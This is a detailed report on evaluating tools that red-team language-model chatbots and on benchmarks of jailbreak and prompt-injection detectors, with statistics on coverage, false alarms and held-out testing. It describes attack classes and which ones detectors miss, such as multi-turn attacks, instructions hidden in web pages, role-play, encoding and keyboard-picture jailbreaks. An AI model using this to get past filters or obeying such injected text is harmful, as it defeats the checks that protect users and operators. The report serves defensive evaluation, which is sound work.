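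Palo Alto Networks sells multi-turn testing as a managed product, and in February 2026 extended it to every type of target the product supports. Its *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* deals mostly with how the product keeps a conversation going. Some chatbots keep no history between requests, so the product resends the whole conversation each time. Others keep a session, so the product copies the session's identifier from each reply into the next request. The customer supplies the settings for this.

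A mistake in those settings could make a chatbot look safer than it is. If every message started a new session, the chatbot would receive a ten-message attack as ten unrelated questions, and the attack would probably fail for that reason alone. The product keeps the full conversation history, so the bank can check whether this happened. Palo Alto Networks doesn't explain there how the product chooses the next message or where the attacks come from.

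Promptfoo tailors its tests to one application. The user describes the application's purpose, and this description guides the attacks, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. Plugins generate the harmful requests, each for one type of weakness, and strategies determine how they are delivered. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* reports 157 plugins in six categories. One category consists of ready-made datasets, so some attacks still come from a fixed collection.

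Generated tests can find weaknesses that a general library would miss. NVISO's test chatbot could retrieve company documents, and its instructions specified which users could ask for them. In one successful test, the attacker posed as a new employee who needed suppliers' prices. Posing as an employee is an old trick, but a general library would be unlikely to contain a request for those particular documents.

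When an attack fails, Promptfoo writes another using the earlier attempts as context. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, it stops at the first success or after the maximum number of attempts. The reported success rate for such tests is therefore the share that succeeded within the limit. A higher limit tends to raise this rate, so the bank should keep the limit the same when it compares two versions of its chatbot.

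| Tool | What its authors fix | What can vary at run time |
|---|---|---|
| garak (Derczynski and colleagues) | The probes, most of their prompts and the scorers | The choice of probes, the transformations and the messages of adaptive probes |
| PyRIT (Lopez Munoz and colleagues) | The attack loop, templates and ready-made strategies | The goal, the attacker model and every message |
| Multi-turn testing (Palo Alto Networks) | How the product keeps a conversation going; its choice of attacks is not documented | The target and its session settings |
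| Promptfoo (Promptfoo) | The types of weakness and the delivery strategies | The description of the application, the requests and the follow-up attacks |

The designs are becoming more alike because their developers borrow from one another. Promptfoo's strategies include GOAT, an attack framework from Meta, and multi-turn attacks from Microsoft. Garak added a GOAT probe in version 0.15.0. A bank that runs two suites may run some of the same attacks twice, and should compare their lists of attack classes before counting the second suite as extra coverage.

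### Attacks from a contest

In a contest, people invent attacks and revise them until one works. Gray Swan, a start-up in Pittsburgh, has run contests on a platform called Arena since September 2024. The first drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models, according to Gray Swan (2024).

Gray Swan relaunched Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes. Contestants attack AI agents, which browse the web or take other actions for a user, by hiding instructions in web pages or other content the agents read. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

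Arena collects attacks on a scale that few in-house teams could match. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in another contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the contestants succeeded at least once. These figures don't show how many attack classes the contestants found, because anyone who finds a trick that works has good reason to reuse it.

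The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, calls such contests "a unique way" to assess how AI systems stand up to attackers. Its staff worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers on a paper about an earlier contest in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people took part in that contest and made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, all of which had weaknesses.

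An attack that works on one model may also work on another, which makes a collection useful beyond the contest that produced it. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says that 15% to 50% of Arena attacks transferred between models. He works for Gray Swan, so he has an interest in the value of its collection. He also argues that static tests, which use attacks that don't adapt to the target, give a false sense of security.

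Contests test only the targets and goals that the organisers choose, so a contest in hiding instructions on web pages may reveal little about customers who gradually talk a bank's chatbot into breaking its rules. Contestants also need more technical expertise to attack agents than they did on the original Arena, where the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack agents.

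Gray Swan uses what it learns from Arena in two commercial products: Shade, which automates red-teaming, and Cygnal, a filter that checks prompts, responses and calls to other software. Gray Swan's *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack* attributes Shade's attack patterns to more than 1.8 million Arena attempts and the company's continuing research. Gray Swan has also announced integrations that let Cygnal work inside other companies' gateways, Bifrost and TrueFoundry.

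Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* criticises competitors for training filters on public datasets that were out of date before the filter was released. The criticism is reasonable, and a steady supply of private attacks should help. Gray Swan also claims to show customers new attacks weeks before they reach public databases. To support that claim, it would need to show when it found each attack and when the attack became public, but its product pages don't give those dates.

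### What 10,000 failed attacks can show

If the bank runs the 10,000 prompts described above and the scorer records no successes, the observed attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could be somewhat higher.

If every prompt is an independent draw from the same pool and the true success rate is *p*, the chance that none of *n* prompts succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.03%.

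This bound applies to further prompts from the same pool, with the same templates, goals and transformations, but not to new attack classes. Each template appears in 250 of the prompts, and a chatbot that resists a template with one goal will probably resist it with the next, so the 10,000 results contain much less information about new classes than 10,000 independent results would.

To estimate how many other classes might work, the bank should treat the 40 classes as its sample. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 7%, so even if the 40 were a random sample of all attack classes, about one in 14 could still work. Sending 100,000 prompts from the same 40 classes would lower the bound for prompts to 0.003% but leave the bound for classes at 7%. Lowering the bound for classes to 1% would take about 300 classes.

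The 7% figure also assumes that 250 prompts are enough to show whether a class works. A class that succeeds with one prompt in 200 would fail all 250 times in about 29% of such tests. If the scorer detects only half of all successes, as it did in NVISO's tiny sample, the bound for prompts doubles to 0.06%.

The biggest problem is that the suite's makers collected the attack classes they knew about rather than drawing them at random. The bound applies to June's new attack only if it resembles the 40 closely enough that it could just as easily have been one of them. If all 40 fit into a single message and June's attack takes ten messages, the February test sets no useful limit on its chance of success.

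A good test report would therefore list the attack classes and the number of prompts in each. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a community security guide, recommends setting minimum coverage in advance, including the number of test cases. It also tells testers to name the threat categories they did not test, because "coverage gaps are findings". For the bank, a note that the suite contained no multi-turn attacks would be more useful than another 10,000 single messages.

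### When the filter and the test share a collection

A test becomes circular when its attacks come from the collection used to train the filter. For example, Gray Swan says on its marketing page *Stop Data Leaks Before They Happen* that it trained its Cygnal filter on techniques from its researchers and Arena, and that it builds "every test scenario" in Shade on intelligence from Arena.

Suppose the bank buys both products and Shade reports that Cygnal blocked 99% of its attacks. This could be because Cygnal is very good at recognising attacks in general, or because it learned from the contests that supplied Shade's tests.

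What a test measures depends on how much it overlaps with the filter's training data. If the same prompts appear in both, the filter may have memorised them. If only the templates are the same, it may recognise their fixed wording whatever the attack's goal. If the templates differ but the attack classes are the same, the test fairly measures how the filter handles new wording, but not how it handles a new class.

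Gray Swan could get better evidence by freezing a version of Cygnal before a contest and testing it on the attacks that contestants then invent. Many of those attacks might still belong to known classes, so someone would have to separate out the new kinds. The product pages don't mention such a test. *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* promises that every new discovery "feeds directly into your defenses" and that every Shade scan includes the latest ones. Customers benefit from quick updates, but the sooner Gray Swan trains Cygnal on a new attack, the less time it has to test Cygnal on that attack first.

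Gray Swan keeps the items in its public benchmarks private so that they stay out of training data. This is a sensible precaution when the company tests other developers' models, but it doesn't separate Gray Swan's own filter from its own attacks.

Buying the filter and the test suite from different companies may not solve the problem either, because both may have used the same public data. Garak's original attacker model was trained on conversations released by Anthropic. Derczynski and colleagues call that data "somewhat stale" because many developers have used it to train models to behave better. A bank would have to ask both companies where their attacks came from, and both may be reluctant to answer in detail.

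The same circularity arises after purchase if the vendor writes gateway rules from a suite's successful attacks and then reruns the suite. The bank would learn more from a second set of attacks that the rule writers had never seen.

Labelling the test sets is an easy improvement. Firmis Labs, a small vendor of security tools, marks its set of 280 old attacks as "Not independent" because it had used them in training. It reports those results separately from results on 278 attacks that it says nobody saw while writing the rules. Outsiders would need the data to check the company's account, but the labels show which result is for unfamiliar attacks.

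### The case for repeating old attacks

Circularity doesn't matter when the aim is to check that an old weakness has stayed fixed, which software engineers call regression testing. A weakness can reopen when the model is updated, when someone rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions, or when a new filter threshold lets more messages through. Running the February attacks again in April is the most direct way to find out whether the chatbot still resists them.

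A fixed suite can also find weaknesses to old jailbreaks with little effort, which matters because customers will have little sympathy for a bank that falls for one that has been on a forum for a year. Gray Swan sells Shade partly for this use, as a test that runs during development "like any other automated test suite". Promptfoo also has a category of regression strategies.

Rubinlake's *Garak*, part of a technology guide for companies, recommends running garak as a baseline before release and after changes to the model or its prompts. It advises users to check successful attacks by hand and not to base the launch decision on the pass rate alone. It suggests adding PyRIT or human testers for multi-turn attacks.

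Results from a fixed library are easier to compare over time than results from tests that a model writes afresh. If Promptfoo generates different attacks in April, a lower attack success rate may mean that the chatbot improved or that the attacks were weaker. The bank can avoid this ambiguity by saving February's prompts and sending them again with the same scorer. For a multi-turn attack, it would have to save the attacker's messages, although they may no longer make sense if the chatbot replies differently. Rubinlake also warns against comparing pass rates between versions of garak, so the bank should rerun the old version before it switches to the new one.

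## Benchmarks built from known attacks

A benchmark tests every detector on the same attacks and harmless prompts, then compares the verdicts with the correct labels. This lets a buyer compare products whose vendors all claim high accuracy. But a benchmark contains only attacks that somebody has already collected, so a good score shows that a detector handles known attack classes, perhaps in new wording or a new setting.

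### How BELLS-O tests detectors

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems from 17 developers. Nineteen are specialised detectors, such as Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard. The other 14 are general-purpose language models that the researchers asked, in one short instruction, whether a text was harmful. None of the three researchers works for a detector vendor. They point out that a similar ranking comes from a vendor whose own products lead most of the categories.

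The evaluation reported each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost separately because the best balance depends on the application. A bank might accept a one-second delay in a chat window but not in a service that makes dozens of model calls per request.

The first dataset tests content moderation, which means recognising undisguised harmful requests. It has 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. In most categories, the researchers wrote 30% of the harmful prompts, took 40% from public datasets and generated 30% with a language model. A second dataset pairs prompts with model responses, 1,000 of them harmful and 300 harmless.

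For the jailbreak tests, the researchers disguised 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests using techniques from a list of 13, including encoding, role-play and burying the request among innocent questions. This produced 6,406 prompts. Another 9,069 came from a tool that applies 843 combinations of tricks to 11 requests. Prompts that share a request tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers widened their error margins. By their estimate, the tool's 8,233 harmful prompts carry about as much information as 155 independent ones. They also used two public collections of jailbreaks and two of prompt injections.

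In the first run, a small Mistral model had easily the highest score, detecting about 97% of the harmful prompts, but another Mistral model had written some of them. The researchers suspected that the detector was recognising the style of a related model. After they had an unrelated model paraphrase the generated prompts, the detector's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A vendor that generates its test attacks with the same family of models as its detector could get a similar boost without noticing.

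### Undisguised requests

The best content-moderation systems detected harmful content at similar rates. Qwen3Guard flagged 94.9% of the harmful prompts and none of the 300 harmless ones, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b flagged 93.5% of the harmful prompts and 0.3% of the harmless ones, taking 0.72 seconds per prompt. The difference in detection could be due to chance. Five systems, some specialised and some general-purpose, detected between 94.3% and 96.1% of harmful responses. The main reason to choose a specialised detector for content moderation is therefore speed, because the typical one was about five times faster.

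Settings can matter more than the choice between two leading products. Qwen3Guard's detection rate is 94.9% when prompts it labels "controversial" count as harmful, but it would fall to 82.3% if a customer let those prompts through.

Detection rates differ widely further down the ranking. OpenAI's free moderation service detected 74.1% of harmful prompts and Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4%. Microsoft's text-analysis service, which is separate from Prompt Shields, detected 52.9% in a single run that Waibl and colleagues treat as indicative only.

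Detection rates also varied by category. The bank would care most about the category that covers scams, fraud and phishing, where the systems detected 74.4% of prompts on average, compared with 90.5% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's moderation service detected 38% of the fraud prompts and Llama Guard 4 detected 50%. A bank that chose a filter by its overall score could get one that is poor at recognising fraud.

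All 24 systems in this test did better on prompts from public datasets than on those the researchers had written. Llama Guard 4 scored 80.6% on the public prompts and 52.0% on the researchers' prompts, and Lakera Guard scored 93.3% and 82.0%. Developers may have trained their detectors on the public datasets or similar ones. Alternatively, the researchers' prompts may have been harder because they were subtler and left out harm to children, one of the easier categories. The results don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason to distrust a score based only on public data.

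### Disguised requests

Lakera Guard, now owned by Check Point, had the highest detection rate on jailbreaks, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak test. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the jailbreaks and flagged only 15.9% of the harmless prompts.

The 81.9% is the rate at which Lakera Guard blocked innocent requests in jailbreak-like wording, such as a question about cooking inside an elaborate role-play or an encoded message, so it does not show how often the product would block ordinary customers. The figure also averages three datasets with equal weight, and in one of them all 836 harmless prompts disguise the same sentence.

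PIGuard, an open detector for prompt injection, flagged 58.5% of harmless prompts in jailbreak-like wording, but only 0.3% of the harmless prompts in the prompt-injection test, which were undisguised. Lakera Guard's rates on undisguised text were also lower than 81.9%, but still high, at 20.3% of plain harmless prompts and 14.0% of harmless responses. The researchers used Lakera Guard's default policy, and other settings could produce different rates.

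Whether it is a mistake to flag an innocent request disguised as a jailbreak depends on the application. Waibl and colleagues label these requests harmless because they want a detector to judge intent rather than form. A bank might disagree, since a customer who wraps a question about opening hours in a jailbreak is probably testing the chatbot's defences. A company that runs role-playing games would lose real users if it flagged such requests.

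How well Lakera Guard separated harmful requests from harmless ones depended on how they were disguised. When a string of nonsense was added to the request, it flagged 92.4% of harmful prompts and 8.0% of harmless ones. With role-play and other psychological tricks, it flagged 99.2% of harmful prompts and 94.0% of harmless ones, so it recognised the trick but did little to distinguish the requests. Recognising a known trick helps when someone uses it for a new purpose, but it doesn't help against new tricks.

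The general-purpose models seem to rely more on meaning. Their median false-positive rate on disguised harmless requests was 14.2%, against 50.4% for the specialised detectors. In five of six comparisons within a model family, the newer or larger model also flagged fewer harmless prompts, but it rarely detected more attacks. GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about $1,050 per million prompts, while Lakera Guard took 0.21 seconds on a free tier. Some general-purpose models also did not always return a usable verdict. The smaller gpt-oss-20b returned one for only 73% of the jailbreak prompts, and its rates exclude the rest. A gateway would need a rule for whether to let those messages through.

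Prompt Guard 2, the small classifier that Cloudflare's AI Gateway uses to detect prompt injection, catches some jailbreaks much more reliably than others. The version with 86 million parameters caught 93.1% of the jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from real users. Its detection rate ranged from zero to 68.9% across the nine groups of techniques in the new dataset. These results are for the classifier alone, and Cloudflare also runs a safety model alongside it.

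An attack class can also be public for years and still get past filters. A 2024 paper described jailbreaks that draw words as pictures made of keyboard characters. In BELLS-O, 17 of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test detected fewer than half of these attacks, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless versions. Some of the misses may not matter, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would have understood the picture and obeyed it.

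The dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of injections and PIGuard 92.1%, while no general-purpose model exceeded 69.2%. Most of that lead comes from one dataset, in which many injections ask for nothing harmful. The researchers asked the general-purpose models about harm, so a model that correctly called such an injection harmless got no credit. On the other injection dataset, GPT-5.2 detected 96.0%, close to Lakera Guard's 99.5%. A bank that used a general-purpose model as a judge could ask it directly about injected instructions and might close much of the gap.

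This table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate for four of the systems.

| System | Undisguised prompts | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 94.9% / 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% / 0.3% | 88.2% / 14.7% | 69.2% / 2.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% / 20.3% | 95.3% / 81.9% | 95.6% / 14.4% |
| PIGuard | Not tested | 72.7% / 58.5% | 92.1% / 0.3% |

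### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of the prompts in BELLS-O are attacks or harmful requests. But attacks are rare in the bank's traffic, so most alarms can be false even at a low false-positive rate.

If 0.1% of 1,000,000 prompts to the chatbot are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. An analyst who spent a minute on each alarm would need about 180 hours to review them all.

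Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *a* the share of prompts that are attacks. Raising *d* from 95% to 100% barely increases precision. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless prompt in 1,050. Precision also depends heavily on *a*, which few companies know. If 1% of prompts were attacks, about 49% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

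BELLS-O is too small to measure false-positive rates this low. Qwen3Guard flagged none of 300 harmless prompts, but Waibl and colleagues note that its true rate could still be as high as 1.3%. In the bank's traffic, about 7% of alarms would be real at that rate, compared with all of them at a rate of zero. The 3/*n* bound for a series of failed attacks also applies to harmless prompts, so the bank would need to test more than 3,000 of them without a false alarm to be fairly sure the rate was below 0.095%.

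Precision measured in a test can mislead when applied to real traffic, as an earlier benchmark shows. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 defences on a wide range of public datasets. One was a 2023 preview version of Microsoft's jailbreak detector. On a set of 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts, it detected 58.5% of the malicious ones, and its precision was 88%, meaning that 88% of the prompts it flagged were malicious.

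Those figures imply about 30 false alarms, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.3%. But 3.5% of the prompts in the set were malicious. If only 0.1% were, the same detector's precision would drop from 88% to about 17%. Granite Guardian 3.0 detected far more of the malicious prompts, 94.4%, but its false-positive rate works out at about 5%, so fewer than one in 50 of its alarms would be real in the bank's traffic. IBM makes Granite Guardian and employs the researchers.

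Zizzo and colleagues also found that false-positive rates vary with the choice of harmless prompts. SmoothLLM, a defence that alters several copies of a prompt and checks whether the model refuses them, did badly on two of the harmless datasets, a problem its original evaluation had not shown. Zizzo and colleagues also trained small classifiers, which lost some accuracy on datasets not used in training but still competed with much larger systems.

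Neither benchmark covers the cloud providers' filters well. Zizzo and colleagues tested an old version of Microsoft's jailbreak detector, and BELLS-O tested a different Microsoft service. Neither included Google's Model Armor or Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. Even recent scores can go out of date without notice. In BELLS-O, Lakera Guard's detection rate on harmful responses rose by 7.8 percentage points in about six months, while its false-positive rate on prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. The researchers think a vendor update is the most likely cause.

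### Matching against stored attacks

A gateway that compares messages with stored attacks should work well against attacks with unchanged wording and less well against reworded ones. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using their own research system.

GuardrailAgent first compares a prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and scores it by its similarity to the three closest. If there is no close match, a language model checks the prompt against written summaries of attack strategies, which the system compiles from research papers. If the prompt passes both checks, the system compares the response to it with stored examples of responses to successful jailbreaks.

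It detected every attack that used either of two famous fixed templates, both of which tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. It caught 70% to 91% of attacks from two methods in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt step by step, depending on the method and the target. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewritten prompts varying more in meaning, since prompts from a template may look different but carry nearly the same instruction.

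There are two reasons for some caution about the perfect scores. First, some test attacks may closely resemble stored ones, because the researchers filled the store from widely used public datasets and the two templates are among the best-known jailbreaks. Second, the templates are of little use against newer models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried both on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 without any added defence, and neither worked on any of 100 harmful goals. Asking directly for the forbidden output worked for 7% of the goals on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. A gateway that blocks these templates perfectly would add almost nothing to those models' existing protection, although it could still help a customer with an older or weaker model.

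GuardrailAgent can also learn from attacks that it missed. When a prompt gets past the first checks but the response shows that it was an attack, the system adds the prompt to its store. Starting with an empty store and no outside material, it went from detecting 3.3% of attacks at the input to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. Most of the gain came from attacks with fixed templates, where a few examples were enough to recognise the rest, and it improved much less on the rewritten attacks. A gateway that learned this way could stop an attack from spreading once it had caught one or two copies, but those copies would first have to get past the input checks and then be detected from the responses.

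When the researchers reworded attacks to make them less similar to the stored prompts, more of them got past the matching step. Overall detection did not fall, because the check against written summaries of known strategies caught many of them. A description of how an attack works can therefore cover more variants than a collection of examples, but someone must already have published the strategy.

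GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, more than the 1% in the bank example. Checking a prompt took 6.8 seconds on average and cost about $0.006, or $6,000 per million prompts. Checking the response took another 3.6 seconds, and few customers would wait through both checks for a chatbot to answer a question about their card.

### Combining defences

A second detector might catch attacks that the first misses. Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defences against 19 attacks. Some defences block harmful prompts, some rewrite the prompt or add safety instructions to it, and some block harmful responses. They found that no single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations made models substantially safer with little loss in answer quality.

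They were careful to give competing attacks the same number of attempts, because the number of attempts can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. When they sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Vicuna, an older open model, the success rate was 58% with five attempts per goal and 98% with 80.

Luo and Han measure a defence's side effects by how often a judge prefers the defended model's answers to those of a reference model. This measure is good at showing whether a defence makes answers worse overall. It is less suited to showing whether the defence would block one harmless message in 100 or one in 1,000, which determines how many false alarms the bank gets.

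Combining detectors can make that problem worse. Suppose the bank runs two detectors, each with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and blocks a message if either flags it. If their errors are independent, together they catch 99.75% of attacks and flag 1.99% of harmless messages. Out of 1,000,000 prompts, the bank would catch about 48 more attacks than with one detector and get about 9,900 more false alarms. Blocking only messages that both detectors flag would cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to about 90%, and about 90% of the alarms would be real.

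Real detectors rarely make independent errors. Two detectors trained on the same public jailbreaks will often miss the same attacks, and in BELLS-O nearly every system did poorly on the same picture-like text. A detector that checks the response instead of the prompt should make different mistakes because it uses different evidence.

Checking responses as well as prompts may add little. Chang and colleagues tested detectors on jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses from a small open model. GuardrailAgent's prompt checks caught 86.3% of them, and its response check raised the total to 88.5%. Llama Guard 4 gained more from checking responses, rising from 59.2% to 64.8%. AutoDefense, another research system, checks only responses and caught 47.3%. The benefit of a response check depends a good deal on the detector, so a bank should ask for the detection rate with and without that check.

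### What the test sets leave out

Waibl and colleagues say that BELLS-O does not test multi-turn attacks, attacks that a program has optimised against a particular model, AI agents, or real traffic. They left out optimised attacks because a detector's score would partly depend on which target model the researchers chose. They include the typical form of these attacks, such as a nonsense suffix, but nobody revises an attack after a detector blocks it, as a real attacker might.

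The researchers also excluded borderline prompts, and expect that including them would raise the false-positive rates. A bank's customers write plenty of such messages. For example, someone whose card has been stolen may ask how thieves use stolen cards, which looks much like a request for help with fraud.

The bank can fill this gap by running a detector in log mode on its own traffic for a few weeks. If only 0.1% of messages are attacks, nearly every flag will be false, so the share of messages flagged will be a good estimate of the false-positive rate. If the detector flags 2% of messages, its false-positive rate must be close to 2%. This test needs no labelled data, and it measures the detector on the kind of messages it will handle, at the threshold the bank intends to use.

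The gap for multi-turn attacks is harder to fill. BELLS-O gives a detector one text and records one verdict, and Luo and Han also limit their tests to attacks that fit in a single message. A detector that follows a whole conversation and one that reads only the latest message could therefore get the same score.

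## Tests on attacks the detector has not seen

In a held-out test, the developer keeps some attacks out of a detector's training data, then checks whether the detector recognises them. The test's difficulty depends on which attacks the developer keeps out.

### Why a random split is too easy

The usual way to test a detector is to shuffle a collection of prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest. Suppose a vendor trains on 80% of the 10,000 prompts in the example suite, which came from 40 templates with 250 prompts each. The training set then contains about 200 prompts from every template, and the test set contains about 50. A detector that had memorised the wording of the 40 templates could score almost 100% on this test and still miss attacks written from a new template.

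The harmless prompts can make the test easier still, because many public datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. If all the emails in a collection are harmless, a classifier can learn to treat emails as safe. This improves its score on a random split, since the emails in the test are harmless too. But the classifier might miss an attacker's instructions in an email that a customer pastes into the bank's chatbot.

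### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much randomly splitting data into training and test sets overstates a detector's performance. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text, about 105,000 prompts in all. Fomin ran the prompts through four open language models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each model, Fomin trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to classify prompts from the numbers the model produced internally.

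For the held-out test, Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a similar one, which left 17. Fomin then trained the probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the 17. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already use this method, called leave-one-dataset-out testing. Fomin pooled the scores and compared them with the results of a random split.

The comparison uses AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

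The probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 with each dataset left out in turn. Across the four models, the random split raised AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. For the Llama 3.1 probe, the lower AUC means that it ranks a harmless prompt above an attack in about 9% of pairs instead of 0.4%.

Detection rates also varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on the smallest model caught none. A good average on held-out datasets is therefore a poor guide to the detection rate on a new one.

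### Whether classifiers learn the dataset or the attack

One explanation for the gap is that the classifiers partly recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using the Llama model's internal numbers and 96.6% using a processed version of them. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset often reveals whether a prompt is an attack.

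This shows only that a classifier could take the shortcut. To test whether one does, Fomin examined the 50 features that most influenced a version of the Llama probe. For 14 of them, leaving out a single dataset cut the feature's influence by at least half, which suggests that each of these features depended on one dataset. The count depends on the cut-off, and Fomin gives a range equivalent to 7 to 28 features.

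Even so, removing the 14 features changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, Fomin erased the information that best distinguished the datasets, and accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Erasing the same amount of random information made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would make the shortcuts hard to train away. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

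Some of the gap may also reflect useful learning. One dataset consists of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, and the Llama probe's accuracy on it fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Fomin left it out of training. A detector trained on thousands of such attempts presumably learns something about how people try to steal passwords, as well as what that dataset looks like.

### Released detectors

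Fomin ran four detectors from other companies as released, with no way to remove datasets from their training. The study therefore reports no held-out gap for these products, and their makers may have trained them on some of the same public data.

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 48.5% of jailbreaks and 0.4% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. These results give some support to combining the two types of model, as Cloudflare's AI Gateway does. A detector from Protect AI flagged 73.6% of jailbreaks but only 8.0% of the injections hidden in emails, documents and similar material. One from Deepset caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

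Fomin also used a general language model as a judge, which needs no training on attacks. It caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden injections, depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given. The version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

### Newly written prompts

Researchers can also test a released detector by writing attacks that its makers cannot have collected. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares the accuracy of ten open safety models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Accuracy fell most for Qwen3Guard, from 91.0% to 33.8%, and least for Granite Guardian 3.2, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

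The two sets are not directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless but only ten of the new ones are, and a lenient model gets harmless prompts right by letting them through. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard detected about 91% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones, so most of its drop in accuracy reflects worse detection. The larger Llama Guard 3 model's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its detection rate fell only from about 22% to 19%.

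Qwen3Guard's makers may have trained it on the public prompts or similar ones, though Young acknowledges that his results can't prove this. His new prompts may also favour styles he expected to work. Some are ambiguous, because a question about a company's procedures from someone who claims to work for a supplier could be honest. Still, BELLS-O found a drop in the same direction, with every content-moderation system doing worse on the researchers' own prompts than on public ones.

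Young argues that customers should judge detectors mainly by how well they generalise. But a small drop in detection between the two sets of prompts doesn't by itself show that a detector works well. Granite Guardian 3.2 caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, and in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of judging it.

Passing off a harmful request as legitimate work is an old trick. Young's test therefore mainly measures how detectors handle new wordings and settings for known types of attack, even though he calls the prompts novel.

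### Classifiers that look at words

Gateways can also use classifiers that are much cheaper than these safety models. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested several that use the frequency of words and short strings of characters, and so don't need the specialised chips that larger models run on. The researchers estimate that the cheapest costs $0.17 per million requests.

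The researchers combined nine public sources of attacks and harmless prompts. On a random split of this data, a LightGBM classifier detected 95.9% of attacks. When they trained it on four of the sources and tested it on the other five, it detected 26.0%. The detection rate of a larger classifier, based on Google's Gemma model, fell from 97.1% to 66.5%.

These detection rates are more informative than the study's main measure, F1, which combines the detection rate with precision. Attacks make up 97% of the prompts in the held-out test, so a detector that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.985. An early version of Prompt Guard scored 0.984 and flagged all 100 harmless prompts.

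The Gemma classifier's F1 was 0.795 when the researchers excluded the five test sources from its training data, and 0.997 when they trained it on a random 70% of the prompts from all nine sources. That 70% would have included most of the test prompts, so memorization probably explains much of the higher score. Another small model, Mamba, detected 97.5% of the attacks. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to its ability to recognize the attacker's intent, but they don't say whether its training data excluded the five test sources.

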